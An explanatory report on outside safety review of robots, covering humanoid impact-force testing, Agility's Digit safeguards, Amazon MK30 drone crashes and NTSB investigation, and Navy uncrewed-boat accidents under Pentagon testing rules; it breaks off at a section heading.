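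Repeating the tests may be difficult. In September 2026 Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots, reportedly to protect details of the hardware. The company now makes the Figure 03, which has softer coverings, so a buyer can't use the July 2025 results to judge how hard the current model hits.

### How to read an impact-force test

The meaning of a claim such as "twenty times the threshold of pain" depends on which threshold the tester used. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), describes two. The lower is the point at which pressure becomes painful, and the higher is the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise. A fractured skull is far beyond both. The risk assessment for a particular job determines which threshold applies.

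For each area of the body, DGUV sets separate limits for impact force, clamping force and surface pressure. Impact and clamping need different limits because a person caught against a wall cannot move away, as someone hit in open space can, and the force may continue until somebody stops the robot.

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so the same force can do very different things to the skin and bone underneath. These are invented examples of a 500-newton blow:

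| Part of the robot that hits | Contact area | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a finger joint | 1 cm² | 500 N/cm² |
| Knuckles | 5 cm² | 100 N/cm² |
| Padded forearm | 50 cm² | 10 N/cm² |

A force limit alone would treat all three as equal. A pressure limit alone could allow a wide, soft surface to push hard enough to knock somebody over without hurting the skin.

Duration matters because a moving part has to lose its momentum during the contact. If a part of mass m moving at speed v comes to rest in time t, the average force is

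F = m·v/t

A 3 kg forearm moving at 2 m/s exerts an average force of 1,200 newtons if it stops in 5 milliseconds. If padding stretches the contact to 50 milliseconds, the average falls to 120 newtons. The peak force is higher than the average in both cases, and people can generally tolerate a higher peak when it is brief.

The measuring device therefore has to deform, as the German panel's did. A rigid plate would shorten the contact and exaggerate the peak force. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, described a prototype that reproduces how different regions of the body deform and records both static and dynamic forces.

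The press accounts of Gruendel's tests do not give the force in newtons, the speed, the contact area, the duration or the body region. His two ratios imply that a skull breaks at no more than about ten times the pain threshold. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the robot hits the head, what it hits with, and whether he used the pain threshold for the head or for another part of the body. The skull figure is also an estimate based on a force reading, so it is subject to error in both the reading and the estimate.

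However, a factor of twenty would be hard to explain away. In the simple spring model used for the German litter robot, peak force rises in direct proportion to speed and with the square root of stiffness. To reduce a blow from twenty times the threshold to the threshold, Figure would have to cut the robot's speed to a twentieth or make the contact 400 times softer, so a thin layer of foam would not have solved the problem if Gruendel's measurement was even roughly right.

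The damage to the refrigerator is much weaker evidence of force. Dividing the energy of the blow by the depth of the dent gives a rough average force, but the energy depends on the speed of the fist, which nobody has reported. If 3 kg of moving arm stopped within 6.4 mm, the average force would be about 900 newtons at 2 m/s and about 3,800 newtons at 4 m/s. A sharp edge might also have torn the steel at a lower force. The gash shows that the robot could strike hard when nobody intended it to, which an impact test cannot show because the tester orders the blow.

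Under DGUV's guidance on robots that work beside people, an operator can do without an enabling switch, a control that someone must hold for the robot to move, only if limits on speed, force and range of motion make every task as safe as it would be with the switch. Nobody may be able to turn those limits off or change them in a way that creates a hazard. By this reasoning, a company that lets staff stand beside a humanoid should be able to show which part of the machine enforces its force limit.

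### How Agility stops Digit

Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, moves containers in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's safety design changed as the company gained experience with customers. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller.

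Agility then put the safety controller inside the robot. It is a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer of the kind that runs factory machinery, and it steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses communication. A control pendant lets the customer's staff intervene on site.

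Agility decided that even this could not guarantee the safety of people nearby. Every Digit it has deployed works in a workcell, an area with physical barriers that separate the robot from employees whenever it could hurt them by moving or falling. Agility's co-founder, Damion Shelton, told US senators in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that Digit handles materials "alongside human coworkers", but those coworkers share a building with the robot and do not work beside it in the workcell.

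Barriers make the force of a robot's blow matter much less, because even a robot strong enough to break a skull cannot hurt someone it cannot reach. They also make the safety case easier to check, since an inspector can measure a fence more easily than a robot's judgement. But a family cannot keep a household robot behind a fence, so Figure's plan to put humanoids in homes requires evidence that they are safe around people without one, which Agility has not needed so far.

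Agility's account explains the purpose of its safeguards but gives no stopping times, failure rates or count of falls. Agility deserves credit for describing the flaw in the external controller, since companies rarely volunteer such information. But it was describing its own product, and it published the account as it prepared to launch the next model.

### What the outside assessment of Digit covers

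Agility says that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment on a customer's production line against the standards of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*, which reports the claim, doesn't name the assessor or the site, so readers can't check who paid for the assessment, which tests it included or whether the assessor had other business with Agility. Passing the assessment also doesn't mean that OSHA approved the robot.

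Agility keeps all its deployed robots behind barriers, so the assessor presumably judged Digit 4 together with its workcell, and the verdict probably doesn't apply to the robot alone. The same robot without the barriers would need a new assessment, and so would a robot with a different body.

Operating experience has the same limit. Punto Informatico repeats Agility's figure of more than 65,000 hours of work for customers. If nobody was injured in that time, which the article does not state, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be 3/65,000, or one injury in about 21,700 hours. A robot working 20 hours a day would reach 21,700 hours in about three years. The bound also covers only work behind barriers, so it is little help in estimating the risk if people could walk up to the robot.

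Agility reports that Digit 4 has moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO warehouse in Georgia with about 98% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of containers moved correctly, about 2,000 went wrong. A safety reviewer would want to see those cases first, because some containers may have landed slightly out of place, while others may have fallen on the floor or needed a person to enter the workcell.

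### Digit 5 and the plan to remove the barriers

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company says the robot is cooperatively safe, so it needs no fence as long as it keeps a safe distance from people.

techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes the design. Sensors and AI software look for people, and the robot can move around them, stop or sit down. Lights and sounds indicate what it is about to do. If someone gets too close, a separate safety controller triggers the response. Sitting is a sensible choice for a machine that weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, because a seated robot has less far to fall.

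The safety controller can respond only to people the robot has detected. If the detection software mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the controller may work perfectly and still do nothing. In Digit 4's workcell, the fence protected people whether or not the robot detected them. An assessor of Digit 5 will have to judge how often the software misses a person, in what light and in what postures, which is much harder than checking a gate switch.

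Agility accepts that this needs evidence. It is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions, and argues that makers should measure how often their models fail, identify the causes, and monitor the models after deployment in case performance declines. These are good principles, but Agility's account does not include detection rates for Digit 5. The company has some time to produce them, since early access is due in the first half of 2027 and general sale by the end of that year.

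### What Fraunhofer IPA's benchmark measures

In May 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA announced a benchmark for makers and buyers of humanoids. Under the benchmark, an independent third party analyses the robots for energy efficiency, cleanroom compatibility, data security "and more" (Fraunhofer IPA, 2026).

The announcement's three named criteria do not include unexpected movement. It may come under "and more", but a buyer should not assume so. A robot could use little power, shed few particles and protect its data, and still hit a refrigerator unexpectedly. Data security overlaps with physical safety in one respect, because an intruder who takes control of a humanoid also controls its arms.

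The benchmark would still help industrial buyers, who otherwise have to rely on makers' specifications. It also shows that an outside laboratory can test humanoids by a common method before the industry agrees on a safety standard.

### The argument over outside review

Makers can reasonably object that reviewers have no finished standard to apply. Agility says many standards for humanoids are still being written, and it prefers rules agreed across the industry to each company's private practice. An outside verdict may mean little without an agreed test, as the German panel found when it had to make up its own criteria. But the objection is stronger for falls than for blows. Engineers have been building devices to measure robot impacts since at least 2012, and limits already exist for different parts of the human body, so a laboratory could test a humanoid's punch today.

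The number of tests is a more practical objection. Testing ten points on a robot against five body regions at three speeds, with ten repeats of each, takes 1,500 impacts. No maker could repeat the whole series after every software update. A separate controller that enforces limits on speed and force would reduce the work, because the reviewer could test the limits once and retest them only when that controller or the hardware changed. Balance is harder to handle this way, because a new walking policy can change how the robot falls, and limits on the arms would not soften the fall.

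Companies also worry about pace. According to the complaint, Figure's stated values include "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless". Shelton warned senators that the United States risks ceding the future of automation to China, whose humanoids he called well designed and highly capable. But he also said that starting in controlled environments was the fastest responsible route and that the industry owed the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Agility expects each safety milestone to open a larger market, which implies that a company would eventually lose customers if it skipped the evidence to save time.

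Secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse. A reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement, and a table of peak forces and stopping times would do little to help competitors copy a robot. Outsiders also find things that makers miss or don't disclose. Shelton cited two papers in which security researchers reported that a Chinese humanoid could be taken over remotely and was sending operating data to a distant server.

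The case for outside review rests mainly on incentives. A company's own safety engineer can test the robot every day, but the people who receive the engineer's warnings can also fire the engineer. Gruendel's allegations, if true, show how little an internal finding can achieve when managers don't want to hear it. If they are false, relying on internal testing has still hurt Figure, because it has no independent test result to answer him with publicly.

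An outside review would not be enough if a confidentiality agreement let only the chief executive see the report. Buyers and investors could demand, as a condition of paying, the full report and notice of any later change to the safety plan. Staff who work beside the robot should also see the report, since they would be the first at risk of being hit.

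## Two Amazon delivery drones that fell at a test site in Oregon

Figure and Agility can largely decide whether an outsider examines a robot that behaves unexpectedly, but drone companies in the United States have less choice. Congress requires the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, and the agency also investigates accidents on test flights with nobody on board. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones switched off their own motors in mid-air, four minutes apart, over a test range in Pendleton, Oregon.

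Both drones were MK30s, six-propeller machines that take off vertically, cruise like a small aeroplane and drop packages of up to about 5 pounds (2.3 kg) from a height of 4 m. Amazon was already using the model to deliver to customers in Texas and Arizona, and was testing new software for it at Pendleton.

### The two falls

Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, it was starting to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). The second did the same at 183 feet (56 m), above a taxiway. Nobody was hurt. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* reports that one drone caught fire after it fell. Claims Journal describes the first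 as destroyed, while RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the two, lists that drone's damage as substantial.

If air resistance is ignored, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 66 m, that is 36 m/s, or about 130 km/h, after a fall of 3.7 seconds. An MK30 can weigh up to 37 kg, so it would hit the ground with roughly the energy of a family car moving at 20 km/h. Cutting the power at once, the category 0 stop that suits a wheeled robot, is about the worst thing that can happen to a drone in flight.

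A drone that loses power while hovering falls almost straight down. If it lost power at its cruising speed of 67 mph (30 m/s), it would travel another 110 m forward before hitting the ground, so the exclusion zone has to cover a wide strip along the whole route. Amazon calls the Pendleton site private and closed, according to GeekWire. None of these accounts explains how the company kept people away from the flight path, or whether an operator could have restarted the motors.

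Drones had crashed at Pendleton before. According to OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022), ten crashes there since 2018 were serious enough to report to the federal government, and nearly all of them involved Amazon's drones.

### How a drone can mistake rain for the ground

The MK30 estimates its height with lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses downwards and times the reflections. If a reflection returns after time t, the distance is

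d = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light. From 66 m up, the ground's reflection takes about 440 nanoseconds. A raindrop half a metre below the sensor can send back a much weaker one after about 3 nanoseconds. If the software accepts the weak reflection, the drone's measured height drops from 66 m to half a metre.

The software shuts the motors down after a landing, which is sensible because spinning propellers are dangerous to anyone nearby. In December, it shut them down while the drones were in the air. NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg attribute this to false lidar readings, which they trace to a software update that had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. DroneDJ (2025) says the update raised the lidar's sensitivity. Greater sensitivity could help a drone find dark ground that reflects little light, but it also makes the lidar detect more raindrops. Amazon has not explained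 publicly why it made the change.

Whether it rained is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The probable cause in RecallCheck's copy doesn't mention rain either. It is given as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power.

The two versions may be compatible. In its report on a later accident at Pendleton, the NTSB used a weather observation made a nautical mile away and 20 minutes after the event. A similar entry for December could easily have missed a light shower. Amazon reportedly linked the fault to light rain, so rain probably played a part. If the air was dry, the fault was worse than Bloomberg described, because the new software could also fail in good weather.

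### The switches that Amazon removed

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs on the drone's underside that are pushed in when it touches down. Such switches are common in aircraft landing gear. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 registered a landing only when two of the three sensors detected one.

With such a vote, a lidar error alone cannot stop the motors. At least one switch has to be wrong at the same time. If each switch has a chance q of wrongly indicating contact, and the two fail independently, the chance that a lidar error leads to a shutdown is

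1 − (1 − q)² ≈ 2q

If q were one in a thousand (an invented figure), about one lidar error in 500 would bring the drone down, compared with every such error on a drone that relies on the lidar alone.

Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the MK30 has no such switches, and that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Nobody has established why Amazon left them out. Engineers often remove parts that look redundant to save weight and money. One source suggested that Amazon left the switches out because the MK30 drops its packages from the air, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 still has to land when it returns to base, however.

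Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

Kudrna is right that nobody can be sure what the switches would have done, since a prong can jam and the claim that they would have helped comes from anonymous sources. But the replacements she mentioned are a weak defence of Amazon, because they either failed to prevent the two crashes in December or were added afterwards. Kudrna also said that Amazon now combines several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which suggests that one could before.

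### One fault in two aircraft

Two identical crashes within four minutes suggest a cause that both drones shared, rather than a cracked part or a loose wire in one of them.

Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on any flight. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that two particular flights both end in a fall is one in a million. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a factor β, the fraction of failures that would affect every unit at once. If p is the chance that one drone fails, the chance that both do is roughly

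β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β at only 10%, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for unrelated causes. For software, β can be close to 100%, because every drone runs the same program and will make the same mistake in the same conditions.

After a first unexplained fall, the team must decide whether to keep flying before it knows the cause. If there is even a 20% chance that the cause also affects the other drones, the next flight in the same conditions has at least a 20% chance of a similar fall, which is 200 times the normal risk in this example. Waiting takes only a few hours, so a test plan should require all flights to stop after an unexplained fall.

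Drones already in the air are harder to deal with. Bloomberg's account suggests that both drones were flying in the same rain, so a ban on take-offs might have come too late for the second. Calling the second drone back early might not have helped either, because the first failed while landing. The best a team can do is clear the ground below and send any remaining drones to land somewhere empty.

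Ten months later, on 1 October 2025, an MK30 on a delivery flight from Tolleson, Arizona, hit the boom of a crane at 9:49 a.m. Amazon had time to hold a second MK30 at the same depot but did not. According to NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), a copy of the NTSB's factual report, that drone left at 9:56 and hit the same crane about two minutes later. The crane operator had already stopped work to look into the first impact.

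Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops twice a day. That morning they scanned at about 6:58, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, so they would not have listed it until midday. That gap explains the first collision. The second also happened because Amazon launched a drone seven minutes after losing another nearby. Either nobody at the depot knew about the loss, or no rule made them wait. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

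### Retesting a machine already in service

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the MK30 in October 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*, and deliveries began in November, so by December Amazon was testing a change to a drone it had already released.

The drone's earlier safe flights were made with the old software, which is easy to overlook after an update like this because the drone looks the same. The team first has to work out which functions the change can affect. A new lidar setting affects the measured height, which is used to determine when the drone has landed, and that result controls the motors. Tracing these links would have shown that a small sensor adjustment could switch off all six propellers.

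A team can then feed recordings from old flights into both versions of the software and check whether the heights ever differ. This is quick and endangers nobody, but it covers only weather the drones have already flown in. To test for rain, the team could mount the lidar on a mast above wet asphalt and turn on a sprinkler. It could also have the new software calculate the height during real flights while the old version stays in control. None of the accounts describes what Amazon did before it used the update to fly the drones.

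Amazon said that it tests aircraft at Pendleton to push them past their limits, and that it expects such incidents. That is a good defence when testers disable a motor on purpose, as they did in a September 2024 test at Pendleton in which two MK30s collided. But landing in light rain is routine for a delivery drone, so the crashes in the rain look more like a failure to check the update on the ground first.

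The closed range kept the fault away from the public if the drones serving customers did not have the same update, but it is unclear from the accounts whether they did. Amazon kept delivering for another 32 days. It had a reasonable case for doing so if those drones ran the older software, but they still had the same lidar and no squat switches.

### How the NTSB is separate from the regulator

The FAA writes the rules for aviation and approves aircraft, so its own decisions can contribute to an accident. If it alone had investigated the Pendleton crashes, it would have been examining a drone it had approved two months earlier. The NTSB is independent of both the FAA and the industry, and it hears appeals against the FAA's decisions on certificates and fines.

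The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to repair a drone. It issued more than 130 recommendations in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. It does not assign blame, and under US law people suing for damages cannot use its accident reports as evidence, although a separate factual report may be admissible. Companies therefore have less to fear from giving investigators their data.

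### The party system

The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant knowledge, usually including the manufacturer and the operator, to join an investigation. They supply engineers, drawings and flight data, and their staff work under an NTSB investigator. Parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB decides the probable cause.

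Critics object that this gives a role to the organisations with the most to lose. An investigator who has never seen the software may not know to ask for the data that a manufacturer's engineers know would embarrass their employer. The company also learns the facts before the public does, which can help it prepare for a lawsuit.

Supporters reply that nobody outside the company understands the machine well enough. An outside expert might need months to understand Amazon's flight logs, while its own engineers could find a dangerous setting in days and correct it across the fleet. The NTSB adopted more than 1,200 investigative reports in 2024 and could hardly employ a specialist for every kind of aircraft.

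Parties can also check one another. After an airliner crash, the aircraft maker, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union all have reasons to challenge an account that shifts blame onto them, much as MIT and Cornell did after their cars collided. This check is weak for the MK30 because Amazon designed the drone, controls its software, employs its crews and runs the delivery service. The only other party that could challenge Amazon's account is the FAA, which approved the design.

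### A drone that took off again after landing

On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing the emergency landing routine of its MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

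In December the drones had behaved as if they were on the ground while they were in the air, and this one took off again after landing. It is unknown whether the two faults were related. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, followed by a loss of control. That explains the collision with the cart but not the second take-off, which is more worrying because someone might have walked up to the drone by then.

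Nobody from the NTSB travelled to the site. The analysis relies on what Amazon reported, including its statement that the drone had no malfunction beforehand. The only other participant listed is an FAA official. The NTSB was legally independent of Amazon, but little of its evidence came from outside the company.

### The pause and the regulator's approval

Amazon stopped all drone deliveries on 17 January 2025. It told Chain Store Age that deliveries would resume once it had finished updating the software and the FAA had approved the changes. It also said that the December crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. In a later blog post, Amazon explained that dust around its Phoenix site could, in extremely rare cases, make the drone's altitude data inaccurate.

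This explanation is only partly reassuring, because the delivery drones had their own weakness in measuring height, whether or not they ever ran the software that failed at Pendleton. Dust can confuse a lidar in much the same way as rain, and Amazon found the dust problem where it was already flying over homes.

The FAA approved the changes, including adjustments to the altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether its inputs fail independently. A second sensor adds little protection if the same dust or rain can cause errors in both.

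### Accidents since deliveries resumed

The MK30 has since had at least four more accidents during deliveries:

| Date | Place | What happened | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane | The NTSB's factual report gives the sequence but no probable cause |
| 18 November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery and made an emergency landing | Cable strike during the climb |
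| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit the side of an apartment building | None in press accounts |
| 20 November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a fibre-optic cable after a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on a roof | Cable strike during the climb; investigation under way |

None of these accidents caused a reported injury. No published account of them describes motors stopping at height, as happened at Pendleton. This is mild evidence that the altitude repair worked. Nobody outside Amazon can calculate an accident rate from the list, because as of November 2025 the company had not published a delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023.

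Amazon also resumed flights quickly after the crane collisions. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the company paused its Arizona flights the next day and planned to resume them the day after that, citing an internal review. The federal investigations had barely begun. A company can find and fix a problem as plain as a gap between obstacle scans within a day, but this time no outsider had checked the repair before the drones flew again.

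The two cable strikes happened at the same point in a delivery, as the drone climbed away from a customer's home. After Waco the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. A year later another drone hit a cable and ended up on a roof in Michigan, tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The electricity company had to cut the power to a nearby home to remove it. This time the NTSB began gathering information. Deciding whether to investigate based on damage saves investigators' time, but it can also mean they miss a fault while it is still easy to fix.

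## US Navy tests of uncrewed boats and the Pentagon's independent testers

The US armed forces mostly test and judge their own machines, whereas the NTSB is independent of both Amazon and the FAA. In June and July 2025, the Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats off California. Public information about them comes from a short Navy statement, videos that Reuters obtained, and anonymous sources. The Defense Department has an office that judges new weapons separately from the people who develop and buy them, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it in May, a month before the first accident.

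### A boat under tow and a boat adrift

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the marina in Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and the captain went into the water. The Navy ended the test early and called in the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

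The Navy would not confirm who made the uncrewed boat. Four people told David Jeans of Reuters that it came from BlackSea Technologies. DefenseScoop's sources initially suggested it was a GARC, the company's 16-foot (4.9 m) reconnaissance boat.

The July accident happened during a separate test that the Navy had designed to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea had built one boat and its rival Saronic the other, but Jeans does not specify whose had stalled. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat lying adrift and a black one approaching at high speed before it hits a wave and rides up. TRT World's *US Navy's drone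 fleet project, aimed to counter China* reports that Reuters identified the GARC partly by its hull marking, GARC-096.

### Software, communication and human error

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

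"Communication" here can also mean messages between programs. An uncrewed boat's onboard system runs the engine and steering, while a separate program, which may come from another company, determines where the boat should go and sends commands to the onboard system. If the two programs interpret a message differently, or have conflicting information about which one is in control, the boat can do something dangerous even when each program works as its developers intended.

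| Possible fault | Boat under tow, June | Collision, July |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The boat accepted a command to start its engine while under tow | Officials were fixing a glitch when the second boat struck |
| Communication | The anonymous source blames links between programs, without details | The same source gives the same explanation |
| Human error | A person may have sent the command | Somebody may have failed to halt the second boat |

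The Navy's preliminary investigation found that the towed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command, but got no answer. Knowing the cause would help the Navy choose a repair, because a badly placed button and a software fault need different fixes. In either case, physically disconnecting the engine with a switch before the tow would have prevented the accident.

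The stall in July would have been a minor failure if the second boat had not kept coming and hit the stalled one. The second boat's sensors may have missed the stalled boat, its software may have misjudged what the sensors detected, or a person may have been steering it. The test team could have guarded against all three by halting every boat as soon as one stopped unexpectedly, as DARPA's officials could do with the driverless cars in 2007.

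### Why people and boats are hard to separate at sea

The Navy has controlled, cordoned-off areas near the harbour for testing uncrewed boats, but the cordon doesn't protect the crews who handle them. Crews tow the boats through marinas to reach these areas, refuel them and recover the ones that break down, all of which brings people close to a machine that may still be able to move.

A tow line also gives the robot a way to hurt people without touching them. When a towed boat overtakes the boat that is pulling it, the line swings round and can drag the towing boat over sideways. The Navy has not described the mechanics of the June accident, but this is a plausible explanation. A boat of mass m resists capsizing with a turning force of at most m·g·z, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and z is the largest sideways distance between the boat's weight and the upward push of the water.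 If the line pulls at a height h above the point where the water resists sideways movement, the boat goes over at a steady pull of about

F = m·g·z/h

For a hypothetical 3-tonne support boat, with z at 0.3 m and h at 1.5 m, that is about 5,900 newtons. A two-tonne boat moving at 5 m/s pulls with an average of 20,000 newtons if its line stops it in half a second. The crew would have almost no time to cast off, so a tow needs both a dead engine and a hook that releases under load.

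A swell can hide a low antenna for a few seconds, so a boat that stops when it loses its radio signal has to wait before treating the loss as a failure. That wait adds to the stopping distance, just as an operator's reaction time does. At 15 m/s (29 knots), slowing at 2 m/s², the boat covers 71 m if it waits one second and 281 m if it waits 15. A short wait keeps the exclusion zone small, but the boat then stops whenever a wave blocks the signal for longer than the wait.

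Each of those stops leaves an obstacle in the water. Unlike a wheeled robot, which usually stays where it is without power, a boat needs a working engine to hold its position against the wind and current. Once the engine has failed or been switched off, a one-knot current carries the boat about 31 m a minute, or 310 m in the ten minutes a team might spend restarting a program. The team has to move the exclusion zone with the boat and report the new position to every other vessel in the test.

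### What happened to the boats afterwards

After the June accident, the Navy command involved held a safety stand-down, a pause in which everyone reviews safety. It said it was adding safety procedures but did not say what they were. The July collision happened within weeks, but during a different test, and new towing rules would not have prevented it.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to two people who spoke to Jeans. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but nobody has confirmed publicly that its software was running on either boat in the collision. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Because tests are meant to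 find faults, this is a fair defence when a boat is damaged, but it is less convincing for an accident that put a support captain in the water.

Both makers' boats went into service within a year. The Navy gave Saronic a $392 million production contract about five months after the collision, and in June 2026 one of the company's Corsair boats picked up two Army aviators whose helicopter had gone down off Oman, according to gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue*. SOF News' *Navy Deploys GARC Sea Drone for Autonomous ISR Operations* cites a Reuters report that the Navy had also deployed the GARC in the Middle East.

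Before the rescue, Saronic ran eight Corsairs for several days more than 70 nautical miles offshore, sometimes without communications. Together they covered over 4,500 nautical miles. Even if none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about one per 1,500 nautical miles. Open water that far out also has far less traffic than a harbour. The trial and the rescue are good evidence that the boat is useful, but little evidence of how it behaves near a stalled boat or a tow line.

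### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

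Both kinds must go through realistic testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to the purpose of a contained trial. The tests must also cover an adversary who adapts and tries to interfere. These requirements apply however the Department buys the weapon. The directive puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set a failure rate or number of trials.

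Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the Department puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of human-supervised defensive system are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

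The rules on retesting are more precise than most robot makers' published policies. The officials must review a weapon again if a change to its algorithms, mission or surroundings takes it outside what they approved. After the first operational tests, the team must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a change to the table of permitted moves between states may mean repeating operational tests of the whole system. For an uncrewed boat, "under tow" and "engine driving" could be two such states, and a sensible table would not allow the boat to move directly between them.

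But the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The GARC is a reconnaissance boat, and neither Jeans nor DefenseScoop mentions weapons on any of the boats, so the directive probably did not apply to the California tests. It also focuses on unintended attacks, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. An accidental collision between boats is a more ordinary danger, which the Navy has to handle under its general safety rules.

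The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public as of early October, though the Department could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so it is hard to tell from it whether the new rules will be stricter.

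Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. This classification affects testing because whether the senior review applies depends on it. A weapon that has passed only the tests for supervised use could become autonomous through a change of instructions, with no visible change in hardware. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without approval, but somebody has to recognise that the use has changed.

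### How the operational test office works

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. Lawmakers feared that poorly tested weapons were reaching the troops, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of reporting by Responsible Statecraft.

A developer's tests check whether a machine meets its specification, and are usually run by engineers who know it well and can choose the conditions. Operational tests check whether ordinary service members can do their job with it in realistic conditions. For an uncrewed boat, a developer might measure how quickly the engine cuts out after a stop command. An operational test might have a tired crew with standard training launch the boat at night, lose the radio link and try to get it back.

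The services run most of these tests themselves. Under the directive, DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and any others that it oversees, and judges whether the testing was realistic enough. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the managers whose programmes are under test. Those managers cannot fire the director, which meets one important condition of independence. However, the defense secretary controls the office's staff and also wants new weapons quickly.

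### The cuts of May 2025

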